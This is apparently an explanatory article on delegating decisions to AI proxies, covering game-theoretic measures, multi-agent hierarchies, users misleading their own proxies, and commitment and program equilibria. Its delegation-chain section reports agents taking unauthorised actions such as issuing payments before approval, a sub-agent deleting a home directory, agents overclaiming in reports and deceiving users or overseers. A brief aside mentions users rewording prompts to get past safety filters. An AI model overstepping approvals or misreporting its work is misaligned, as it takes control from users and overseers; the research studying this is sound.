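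Simulations of random games confirm that the formulas behave as intended, but real settings such as roads, markets and calendars have structure that could make cooperation much easier or much harder. The simulations also left out strategies that mix moves at random, because no known method finds all the relevant ones in large games.

Using the measures in practice would mean estimating them from observations. Alignment is the easier one to estimate. One can calculate it from a sample of outcomes and their value to the proxy and the principal, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. It doesn't matter how the proxies came to choose those outcomes, as long as the sample is varied enough.

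Capability is harder because it depends on what the proxies could have done instead. An observer who only sees two cars sharing the motorway can't tell whether splitting up would have been better. Watching the cars together doesn't show how well each would do alone, either. Sourbut and colleagues assume that the observer sees both situations and that no utility is negative. They can then calculate an upper limit on collective capability by dividing the lowest average utility observed by the highest. The limit is 3/4 if the two cars sometimes split up by luck, and 3/3, or 1, if they always share the motorway. Their true collective capability is 0 in both cases, so the limit is correct but tells the observer very little.

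Even the estimate of alignment requires the principal's utility for each outcome. Few people could supply that, and the number of possible outcomes is often enormous.

### What the model leaves out

The one-to-one pairing excludes people with several proxies and assistants shared by a family. The assumption of full delegation excludes most of the arrangements in the previous section. Dana can't take the wheel when she sees the traffic, and her car can't ask whether she would mind a slower road. Nor can the model represent the agents in Pan and colleagues' negotiations that did better because they could consult a user.

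The principals also take the game as given. A real principal might choose or instruct its proxy based on how it expects the other side's proxy to respond. Sourbut and colleagues mention this possibility but do not pursue it.

Collective capability also leaves out the effects on outsiders. Two shops' pricing programs that learn to keep prices high would score well, since the measure covers only the shops and their programs. Sourbut points out that cooperation and collusion rely on much the same abilities, and that the hunters in the essay, who cooperated with each other, were colluding against the mammoth. The model can account for the customers by including them as principals, but then they need proxies too.

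### When a proxy appoints further agents

A delegation game treats each proxy as one decision-maker with one set of preferences. But the proxy buying a used bicycle might send one agent to research prices and another to examine the photographs, and those agents might appoint others. The proxy's alignment with the buyer then depends on the whole chain of agents.

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a chain in which a client instructs a wealth manager, who instructs an AI. The manager is the client's agent and the AI's principal. The manager's instructions to the AI must stay within what the client has allowed, whereas two clients of equal standing who share one agent compete for its services.

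An AI can also be in the middle of the chain, supervising other AIs. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that an AI supervisor is like an employer who can't see what the staff know or do. Each sub-agent reads material that the supervisor never sees, and its explanation of a result may not match how it produced that result. Rauba et al. recommend remedies from economics, such as monitoring, screening agents before use and rewarding good results. These remedies matter most when sub-agents have aims of their own. The evidence that sub-agents have such aims comes largely from staged tests in which language models deceived their overseers.

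Chains can also go wrong when every agent is trying to help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple formula. If each agent in a chain of *k* loses a share ε of the user's intent, the total loss is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If each step loses 3 per cent, five agents lose 14.1 per cent in total and ten lose 26.3 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula assumes that every step is equally harmful.

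Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, measured the damage in 600 simulated office tasks. In each, the user asks for some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. An agent might have to check a batch of supplier payments and prepare it, for example, but issue nothing before the user approves. The tools for issuing payments are available all the same. Nobody tries to trick the agents. Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to single agents, to groups of equals, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide up the work and only the agents at the bottom use the tools. The averages for five models were:

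| | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Eight equals | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Adding a third level of supervisors raises completed work by half a point and unauthorised actions by 8 points. The group of eight equals has as many working agents as the three-level hierarchy, so the number of working agents alone doesn't explain the difference. But the deeper hierarchies also involve more handoffs and tool use, and the experiment can't separate their effects from the effect of depth.

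Delegation has a benefit as well as a risk. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in 1,200 controlled runs, all six models tested reviewed more of the material when they were required to use sub-agents. When the review was still incomplete, though, their reports remained misleading.

### How a restriction gets lost

Xu and colleagues attribute their results to restrictions weakening when a supervisor restates the task. A language model that judged the records placed more than 70 per cent of these losses at the first handoff, even in the deepest hierarchies. The formula with equal losses at every step therefore describes these chains poorly, and shortening a long chain may not help much.

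But lost restrictions can't explain most of the unauthorised actions. With Qwen3.7 Plus in a three-level hierarchy, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the judge found a weakened or missing restriction in only 1.3 per cent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.0 and 1.0 per cent. The judge is unlikely to have missed nearly all the losses, given how well it matched human raters, so the agents at the bottom probably overstepped restrictions that had reached them intact in most cases. Something else about working under supervisors must encourage this, perhaps the pressure to finish assigned work.

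The explanation fits GPT-5.6 Sol much better. All-Sol teams lost the restriction in 44.7 per cent of tasks, the highest rate of any model, but rarely took unauthorised actions as a result. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and delegated the work below it to the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, unauthorised actions in hierarchies rose from 1.0 to 24.9 per cent. All-Nano hierarchies averaged about 9 per cent, so the mixed team was worse than either model by itself. Combining a strong lead with cheap workers is the natural way to save money, but testing each model separately would not have revealed this problem.

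*EAIR* (2026) tested agents that pass information about a business deal from one to the next. At the first handoff, 137 of 146 summaries dropped the manager's expressions of uncertainty, while the scope of the deal survived almost unchanged. In the same way, an agent could report that a bicycle seller will include delivery when the seller said only that they might.

A restriction can lose its force even when it stays in the text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, describe a task in which a document needs security approval before anyone sends it outside the company. A reviewer correctly notes that the approval is missing. The handoff then calls the approval a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline, and the last agent sends the document. When the researchers passed the reviewer's finding on directly, it kept its force every time. After a simulated series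 of condensed summaries, it lost its force in 97.2 per cent of cases, and the last agent chose the forbidden action in 31.9 per cent. Handoffs that left the problem for somebody else weakened the finding less often (76.7 per cent) but led to the forbidden action more often (60.8 per cent).

These percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to produce particular distortions, and the last agent's rules allowed it to proceed despite a caveat. The repairs they tested are more informative. In one comparison, the last agent chose the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of cases without any repair. Restoring the reason for the restriction reduced this only to 73.4 per cent, while restoring the label that told the agent to stop reduced it to zero. For a buyer who tells a proxy "100 at the very most", it therefore matters more that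 the next agent receives "stop at 100" instead of "budget 100" than that it learns the reason for the limit.

### Permissions, checks and liability

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) set out how such chains should work. They define delegation as dividing up a task and also transferring authority and responsibility, with clear limits and some basis for trust. One of their concerns is what management scholars call a zone of indifference, the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. An AI agent typically complies with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a slight misunderstanding at the top of a chain can pass all the way down unquestioned. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is doubtful in context and to query it.

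They also propose that an agent that appoints another should give it only the permissions that the subtask needs. The buyer's proxy might have access to a bank account, but the agent that examines photographs should not. Xu and colleagues recount a case from July 2026 that illustrates the risk of granting broader access. A user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent that had access to the whole file system.

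Xu and colleagues tested a version of this rule, in which each agent passed on a list of permissions that could shrink but never grow. It eliminated unauthorised actions, but the agents cut far too many permissions because they couldn't foresee what the work they delegated would need. The cuts blocked up to 54.5 per cent of necessary actions and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 points. Checking each action against the user's original request worked better. It reduced unauthorised actions for every model, though it did not eliminate them, and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. The rule that Tomašev and colleagues favour may still work if a person or a fixed program sets the permissions, since the failure came from letting the agents set them.

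Checking the results is hard for similar reasons. If agent A appoints B and B appoints C, A may have no contract with C and no way to see its work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B check C's work and send A a signed report, so that A only has to judge how well B checks. Liability would follow the same path. If C overlooks a cracked frame, B is still liable to A and can claim against C in turn.

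A signature proves who wrote a report but doesn't show that the report is true. The agents that misled their own users in Pan and colleagues' negotiations could have signed their misleading messages. Tomašev and colleagues suggest independent certification of B's methods, and deposits that an agent forfeits if its work proves faulty. Software has no money of its own, so somebody else has to put up the deposit.

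In a long chain, the user can't reasonably audit every agent, and responsibility may end up with nobody. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the user for new authority. Stopping brings the user back into the decision, but too many requests lead to careless approval, so Tomašev and colleagues would reserve them for cases with high stakes or much uncertainty. The agents would then have to recognise those cases, which the models in Pochampally's benchmark did unevenly.

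## Why people may gain by misleading their own proxy

Dana lost out on the motorway because her car had the wrong objective, but people can sometimes gain by giving their own proxy false information. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that this can happen when the other side's proxy adapts to what the person's own proxy does. Advising people to describe their wishes to a proxy as accurately as they can is therefore often a mistake.

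### The game between the users

In their model, each user *i* has a true type *s*ᵢ, such as a production cost or the value of an item. The user reports a parameter *p*ᵢ to a proxy, and it may or may not equal *s*ᵢ. The proxies then play the same game with one another *T* times, and each sees what all of them did in earlier rounds. A proxy tries to maximise utility as calculated from the report, but the user's payoff depends on the truth:

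*U*ᵢ = (1/*T*) × Σ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵗ)

Here *a*ᵗ denotes the actions of all the proxies in round *t*. The reports matter only because they influence these actions. Users choose their reports in what Kolumbus and Nisan call the meta-game. A meta-game is "manipulation-free" if truthful reporting by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user could gain by being the only one to lie.

The proxies learn by regret minimisation. A proxy's regret is the most it could have earned by repeating one action in every round, given what the others did, minus what it actually earned. If a proxy has earned 25 over 1,000 rounds and the best fixed action would have earned 27.8, its regret is 2.8, or 0.0028 per round. A proxy is regret-minimising if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Many standard learning methods achieve this, though they don't model the other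 side's aims and aren't designed to punish or reward anyone.

When all the proxies learn this way, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action. A game can have many such patterns, and Kolumbus and Nisan prove that play may then never settle down. Their results here therefore concern games with only one such pattern, which is also the Nash equilibrium. In these games, the proxies' average play approaches the equilibrium of the game their users reported, which may differ from the game the users are in.

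### Two firms and a false cost

Suppose two firms make the same product and each lets a proxy decide how much to produce. If they produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the market price is 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. Each firm's cost is 1/2 per unit. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Firm 1 reports a cost of *x*₁ to its proxy and firm 2 reports *x*₂. Firm 1's proxy therefore tries to maximise *q*₁(1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *x*₁), and its best output is (1 − *q*₂ − *x*₁)/2. The same holds for firm 2 with the numbers swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

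*q*₁ = (1 + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁)/3

and a price of (1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂)/3. If both firms report 1/2, each produces 1/6 and the price is 2/3. The margin over cost is 1/6, so each firm earns 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

To see whether firm 1 should lie, multiply its output by the price minus the true cost:

true profit = (1 + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁)(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1/2)/9

If firm 2 is truthful, firm 1's profit is *x*₁(3/2 − 2*x*₁)/9. This is zero at *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₁ = 3/4, and highest halfway between them, at 3/8. Firm 1 then produces 1/4, firm 2 produces 1/8, and the price is 5/8. Firm 1's margin is 1/8 and its profit is 1/32, which is 12.5 per cent more than it earned by telling the truth.

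All of this gain comes from the rival's reaction. A proxy misled into treating its costs as low produces more, which by itself hurts its owner. If firm 2 kept producing 1/6, the misled proxy would produce 11/48 and firm 1 would earn about 0.024, less than the 0.028 it earns by being honest. But firm 2's proxy learns to produce less in response to firm 1's higher output.

Firm 2 can lie too. Firm 1's best report against any *x*₂ is (2 − *x*₂)/4, found by setting the slope of the profit formula to zero. When both firms follow this rule, *x* = (2 − *x*)/4, so each reports 2/5. Each then produces 1/5, the price falls to 3/5, and each earns 1/5 × 1/10 = 1/50.

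| Reported costs | Outputs | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 (0.028) | 1/36 (0.028) |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 (0.031) | 1/64 (0.016) |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 (0.020) | 1/50 (0.020) |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms would prefer that neither lied, but a firm that returned to reporting truthfully while its rival reported 2/5 would earn only 0.018. Customers benefit from the lower price.

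With other costs, a firm may be able to become a monopoly by misreporting its cost. Suppose firm 1's true cost is 0.3 and firm 2's is 0.6. If both are truthful, firm 1 earns 0.111 and firm 2 sells a little. If firm 1 reports 0.2, its proxy produces 0.4, which lowers the price to 0.6. Firm 2 can no longer sell at a profit, and firm 1 earns 0.12. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in every two-firm game of this kind, total output is at least as high when firms lie as when they are truthful. Such a game is manipulation-free only if at least one firm would produce nothing under truthful reports, or if both have costs of zero and so can't report anything lower.

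### Acting as if one had moved first

In the second row of the table, firm 1 earns exactly what it would earn as a Stackelberg leader, meaning a firm that announces its output (here 1/4) and leaves its rival to respond. Firm 1 makes no announcement, but its false report makes its proxy behave as though it had.

The same trick can help someone who has a dominant strategy, an action that is best whatever the other side does. Suppose a seller's proxy chooses every day between careful and cheap packing, while a buyer's proxy chooses between a small and a large order. The payoffs are invented, but they follow the pattern of an example in Kolumbus and Nisan. The seller's payoff comes first:

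| | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Careful packing | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Cheap packing | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Cheap packing always earns the seller 1 more than careful packing, so a truthfully instructed proxy learns to pack cheaply. The buyer's proxy learns to order little, and both sides get 2. If the seller instead falsely tells the proxy that careful packing is worth 5 whatever the buyer orders, the proxy packs carefully every day and the buyer's proxy learns to place large orders. The seller then gets 3 and the buyer 4, so the lie makes both sides better off.

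Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a player with a dominant strategy can gain by misleading their own proxy if they would do better by moving first with some other action and the proxy accepts a wide enough range of reports. The buyer cannot gain this way while the seller is honest, because the seller's proxy will pack cheaply whatever the buyer's proxy does.

The seller may be able to misreport only one number, such as the value of careful packing when the order is small. Reporting 5 instead of 1 makes both proxies vary their choices. The seller's proxy packs carefully half the time, the buyer's proxy places large orders three quarters of the time, and the seller averages 3 while the buyer averages 2.5. A bigger exaggeration brings the seller close to 3.5, since their proxy can still pack cheaply half the time. The buyer can respond by falsely telling their own proxy that a small, carefully packed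 order is worth almost 4. The seller's proxy then packs carefully nearly all the time, and the payoffs return to about 3 for the seller and 4 for the buyer.

When both players misreport, they sometimes get the same payoffs as if both had been truthful. In a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, truthful reports give the players 1/5 and 1/3 on average. The first player can raise 1/5 to 1/3 by understating the value of one kind of match. But when both players misreport as well as they can, their average payoffs return to 1/5 and 1/3. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in all two-by-two games of this type.

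### Managers with the wrong incentives

Economists found much the same effect in the 1980s, with managers in place of software. *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1989), a reprint of a 1985 paper by John Vickers, gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Entry is profitable only if the monopolist doesn't fight. A monopolist who cares about profit will give way once the newcomer has arrived, so its threat to fight isn't credible. If the monopolist's managers like to fight, the threat becomes credible and may keep the newcomer out.

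Vickers also modelled firms that choose quantities. In this model, as restated in Lambertini's *Delegation and Cartel Stability*, a manager maximises profit plus θ times output. Each unit brings the manager a bonus of θ, so the manager acts as if it cost θ less to make. With the numbers used above, the best θ is 1/8 if only one firm has such a manager and 1/10 if both do. Managers therefore act as if the unit cost were 3/8 in the first case and 2/5 in the second, the same costs as in the two false reports.

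Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, reach the same result with a different contract. Owners reward their managers for a mixture of profit, with weight α, and sales revenue, with weight 1 − α. Because costs are not subtracted from revenue, the manager treats a cost of *c* as α*c*. In this example, both owners choose α = 4/5. The managers act as if the cost were 2/5, and each firm produces 1/5 and earns a profit of 1/50.

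The two theories differ in what the rival must know. Fershtman and Judd assume that each manager knows the other's contract, and the owners want this because a secret incentive would not change what the rival does. They suggest that managers would eventually work out one another's incentives from repeated dealings, but they don't model that process. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, nobody sees the false report or needs to infer it, because the rival's proxy only has to respond to the quantities on the market.

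Fershtman and Judd also show that whether owners gain by overstating or understating costs to their managers depends on whether firms set prices or quantities. When firms with similar products set prices, each responds to a rival's low price by lowering its own, so owners want managers who overestimate costs. Suppose each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price, and a unit costs 0.5. Managers who maximise profit charge 1 and earn 0.25 for each firm. In the equilibrium between the owners, managers act on a cost of about 0.57, charge 1.05 and earn 0.26, so both firms gain while customers pay higher prices. Learning proxies should respond to overstated costs in the same way, which would be worse for customers than the quantity example.

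The incentive is weaker with more competitors. In the quantity example, each manager would act on a cost of about 0.46 with ten firms and 0.49 with fifty. An owner can also stop a rival from influencing the manager by ordering the manager to produce a fixed output. If both owners order 1/6 and the market is certain, neither can do better. But a manager or proxy with a fixed order can't respond to a sudden rise in demand, so the owner gives up much of the reason for delegating.

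### Bidding proxies

Advertisers already report values to software that bids for them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, because the bid determines whether one wins but not what one pays. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people who bid for themselves should bid less than the item is worth to them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that these incentives reverse when people use proxies that learn how to bid. Users gain by misreporting their values to their proxies in second-price auctions and do best by reporting them truthfully in first-price ones.

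Most of their simulations use a learning rule called multiplicative weights. As *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes it, every possible action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the proxy multiplies each action's weight by 1 plus a small number times that action's payoff. It then picks its next action with probability proportional to the weights. If the small number is 0.1, a bid that would have earned 0.5 gains 5 per cent in weight.

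Suppose two such proxies bid against each other in repeated second-price auctions, one for a user who reports a value of 1 and one for a user who reports 0.5. Neither proxy can bid more than its user's report. The first soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. After that, every bid the second proxy can make loses and earns nothing, so its weights stop changing. It keeps bidding across the range from 0 to 0.5, so the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5.

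A user whose true value is 0.4 can exploit this. If they report it honestly against a rival who reports 0.5, they always lose. If they report 1, they win almost every auction, paying about 0.27 and gaining 0.13 each time. The rival could win the item back only by reporting more than 1, and would then pay at least about 0.5 on average, which is all the item is worth to them. So the item can go permanently to the person who values it less.

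In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a winning bid of 0.51 earns more than one of 0.9. The winning proxy therefore lowers its bid until it is just above the most the other proxy can profitably bid. The losing proxy's bids can't drift downwards as before, because if the winning bid fell below the losing user's reported value, the losing proxy could outbid it at a profit. The price settles near the lower of the two reported values, which is the price a second-price auction is meant to produce, and the users have no reason to misreport their values. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for learning methods that rarely choose actions with a poor record, provided that average play settles down, as it did in their simulations.

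The result doesn't extend to every first-price auction. In one version, two advertisers who both value a click at 1 compete for two advertising slots, and the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one. In equilibrium, one advertiser reports as high a value as possible and the other reports about 0.54. Together they keep 89 per cent of the total value. The auctioneer gets the other 11 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if both were truthful. Each advertiser would rather be the one who exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money. This analysis relies partly on a formula that fits the simulated bids well but that Kolumbus and Nisan couldn't derive.

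Second-price auctions have a further weakness if proxies' users can pay one another. According to *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the user with the highest value can then arrange payments that lead all the other proxies to bid zero.

### Does this apply to language models?

The auction simulations ran for tens of thousands of rounds or more, but a language model that negotiates the purchase of a bicycle deals with the seller once. The seller's proxy therefore has only a handful of offers to learn from. A false report could still help the buyer. A buyer who will pay 100 might tell the proxy that the limit is 80, so that it refuses 85 and the seller lowers the price. But if the seller won't go below 85, there is no deal, and the lie costs the buyer a gain of up to 15.

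A language model may also be able to anticipate how the counterparty will respond, which a regret-minimising proxy can't do. In the quantity example, a proxy that understood how its rival learns, and knew that the true cost was 1/2, would produce 1/4. Its owner would earn 1/32 without lying. Lying to such a proxy would backfire. If told that the cost was 3/8, it would produce 3/8 and push its rival down to 1/16, and the price would fall to 9/16. The owner would earn about 0.023, less than the 0.028 earned when both owners report truthfully to ordinary learning proxies. Whether misleading a proxy benefits its owner therefore depends on how well the proxy can anticipate its rival, which the owner may not know.

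Tests of strategic reasoning in language models give mixed results. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) told models everyone's preferences and had them submit their own to procedures that match participants with partners. Under the simple Boston mechanism, models that misreported their preferences got better partners. Under a more complicated procedure, models that misreported often did worse than if they had been honest. The models were misleading the procedure, so the study did not test what happens when someone misleads a model.

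A language model could also question what its user says. Kolumbus and Nisan's proxies accept any number, but a model with access to the firm's accounts might find that a unit costs 1/2, and either raise this with the user or use that figure without telling them. The user would then lose the advantage of the lie. The model might also reveal the true cost in messages to the other side.

In the closest experiment to date, Dube (2026, *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*) had 25 commercial language models from five providers bid for a client in a first-price auction. The only competitor was a random bid between 0 and 300, so the best bid was half the client's value. Seventeen models bid exactly half the reported value, up to the limit of 300, and their clients had no reason to lie. Dube then added a cap, not disclosed to the models, that counted only 40 per cent of any part of a bid above 40.

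If a client with a value of 200 reports it truthfully, the model bids 100 and the cap reduces this to 64. If the client reports 380, the model bids 190 and the cap reduces this to 100, the bid the client wanted. This exaggeration raises the client's expected gain from 29.0 to 33.3. Exaggerating also increased the gain with all 25 models, and for the seventeen the best report averaged 1.76 times the true value.

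Dube concludes more generally that being honest with a proxy is best exactly when the proxy's response to an honest report is the best action that any report could have produced. A limit that alters the proxy's choice afterwards can therefore reward exaggeration, but exaggeration doesn't help if the proxy knows the limit and picks the best permitted action. Dube suggests that users who reword prompts to get around a model's safety filter are responding to the same incentive, although the experiment tested only an artificial cap on bids.

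This experiment kept the competitor's bids fixed, so it leaves out the reaction that Kolumbus and Nisan's results depend on. In the quantity example, producing 1/6 is the best response to a rival who produces 1/6, so a person whose rival's output was fixed at that level would have no reason to lie to their proxy.

No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to cover language-model proxies that represent both sides and adapt to each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has models bargain over supply contracts, but the researchers set the models' objectives, so no user decides what to report. Researchers could fill this gap without much difficulty by having two language models play the quantity game for many rounds, varying the costs each model is told, and calculating profits from the true costs. If a report of 3/8 earned more than a truthful one, the models would be behaving like simple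 learners. If it earned less, either the rival was failing to adapt or the misled model was already planning ahead, and researchers could tell which from the quantities.

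## Proxies as commitments: visible instructions, readable programs and agreed changes to the game

A false report to one's own proxy can work even if the other side doesn't know about it, but an instruction that the other side can see works by changing what they expect, and therefore what they will accept. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's work from 1956 and 1960. In the paper's example, a player commits to a strategy by sending an agent with irreversible orders to play it. A commitment here is a restriction on one's own later actions that changes how others respond.

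### A proxy that cannot pay more than 70

Suppose flexible proxies in the bicycle sale, where the two limits are 60 and 100, would settle on 80, so that each side gains 20. The buyer now sends a proxy that cannot pay more than 70, and the seller knows that nobody can change this. The seller can accept 70 and gain 10, or refuse and gain nothing. The price is therefore 70, and the buyer gains 30 by giving up the ability to pay more. A buyer who merely said "70 is my limit" would achieve less, because the seller could guess that the buyer would rather pay 80 than lose the bicycle.

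The seller can do the same with a proxy that cannot accept less than 90. If both sides have to choose their instructions before seeing the other's, the gains are as follows, with the buyer's first:

| | Seller's proxy is flexible | Seller's proxy cannot go below 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's proxy is flexible | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Buyer's proxy cannot go above 70 | 30, 10 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this pattern Chicken. Each side wants to be the only one that commits. In one equilibrium the buyer commits and the seller gives way, and in another the reverse happens. In a third, each commits half the time. The sale then fails a quarter of the time, and each side gains 15 on average instead of the 20 they would get if neither could commit.

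Committing first helps only if the other side finds out about the commitment in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. In the bicycle sale, 60 per cent of the surplus is 24, so the buyer's proxy could not pay more than 76 and the seller's could not accept less than 84. No sale would be possible, even though neither demand is extreme.

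Binding promises can also be used for extortion, even when the threat is to give somebody money. Ramírez and colleagues give an example in which a supplier chooses high or low production and a buyer chooses high or low consumption. Without any offer, both choose high and each gets 10. The buyer then commits to paying the supplier 2 for low production unless the supplier agrees to pay the buyer 3. If the supplier declines, low production becomes its better choice whatever the buyer does. The buyer responds with low consumption, and the supplier ends up with 6, including the payment of 2. Accepting leaves the supplier with 7, so it pays the 3, and the buyer gets 13 without having to carry out the threat. When Ramírez and colleagues simulated such offers with learning algorithms, play did not always reach the predicted result, and some of those making offers would have done better by not making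 them.

### Contracts that everyone can see

Two owners who send managers into a market can do far better than the buyer and seller above. In the earlier example of two firms with a unit cost of 1/2, rewarding managers partly for sales lowered each firm's profit from 1/36 to 1/50, but that result depends on the type of contract. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that when the contracts are common knowledge, owners can make any Pareto-optimal outcome the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats nobody would carry out.

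A hypothetical contract shows how the owners could share a monopoly profit. Each owner publicly promises the manager a bonus if the firm earns at least 1/32. A manager who cannot reach the target earns as much profit for the firm as possible. Together, the two firms can earn at most 1/16, at a total output of 1/4, so both managers can collect the bonus only if each produces 1/8, which makes the price 3/4.

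Suppose one owner switches to another contract. If the rival still reaches its target, it earns at least 1/32, which leaves at most 1/32 for the owner who switched. If the rival misses its target, its manager maximises profit, and the most anyone can earn against such a manager is the profit of a firm that moves first, also 1/32. Neither owner can gain by switching, and customers pay 3/4 instead of the 2/3 they would pay if the managers just maximised profit. This contract also permits less equal outcomes, but Fershtman and colleagues show that better-designed contracts can exclude them.

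The owners may even revise their contracts before the managers start, as long as the final versions are public. According to *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, they can reach any market equilibrium that pays them at least as much as ordinary strategic delegation, including the one with the highest joint profit.

Secrecy removes most of this power, because the other side can't respond to a contract it can't see. Against a seller holding out for 80, a hidden limit of 70 only loses the buyer a gain of 20, so the buyer has no reason to set one and the seller has no reason to believe in it. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) proves more generally that hidden contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating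 the agent.

Secret revisions have much the same effect as secret contracts. If the buyer can raise the limit to 85 by text message, a seller who knows this will refuse 70 and wait for the buyer to send the message.

Katz adds that the conditions for this result usually fail in practice. Contract terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may then commit the principal as a side effect. For example, to prevent fraud, a company might limit how much its purchasing software can spend. Sellers who know that such limits are customary may believe there is one even if they can't see it, because the company would want it even if it had no effect on the bargaining.

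### Programs that read each other

A public contract can also refer to the other side's contract. This is easy with software, because one program can read another before either acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave this idea its standard form in 2004 and called it program equilibrium.

Suppose two people trade by post. Each can send what they promised (cooperate) or send nothing (defect), with these payoffs:

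| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is better whatever the other does, so two proxies that choose independently both defect and each person gets 1. In the program version, the game has three steps:

1. Each person submits a program, which they cannot change afterwards.
2. Each program receives the full text of the other one.
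3. Each program chooses whether to cooperate or defect.

Suppose both people submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each person gets 3. If one person submits a different program instead, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both to submit the matching program. It is also an equilibrium for both to submit a program that always defects, because no other program does better against one that always defects.

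Tennenholtz also proved a much broader result, restated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves against opponents trying to minimise their payoff. That minimum is 1 here. If one program always cooperates and the other defects half the time, the first person averages 1.5 and the second 4. Both averages are above 1, so this arrangement is also possible in equilibrium, and the cooperation that readable programs make possible may benefit one person more than the other.

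The matching program is also fragile. If two people write the same program but one adds an extra space, the texts differ and both programs defect. People who use proxies from different companies could hardly rely on this method.

One repair is to compare what the programs do instead of how they are written. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most *k* symbols and defects otherwise. The proof is easy when the opponent always cooperates. If the proof system proves only true statements, no such proof exists for an opponent that always defects, so no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

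Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. If a short enough proof of mutual cooperation existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement that they cooperate would be true. The proof system can verify this reasoning. Under Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The two programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still holds with a limit on the length of proofs, if the limit is large enough.

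*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) translates this theory into about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The paper also settles what happens when DupocBot plays against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and the proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

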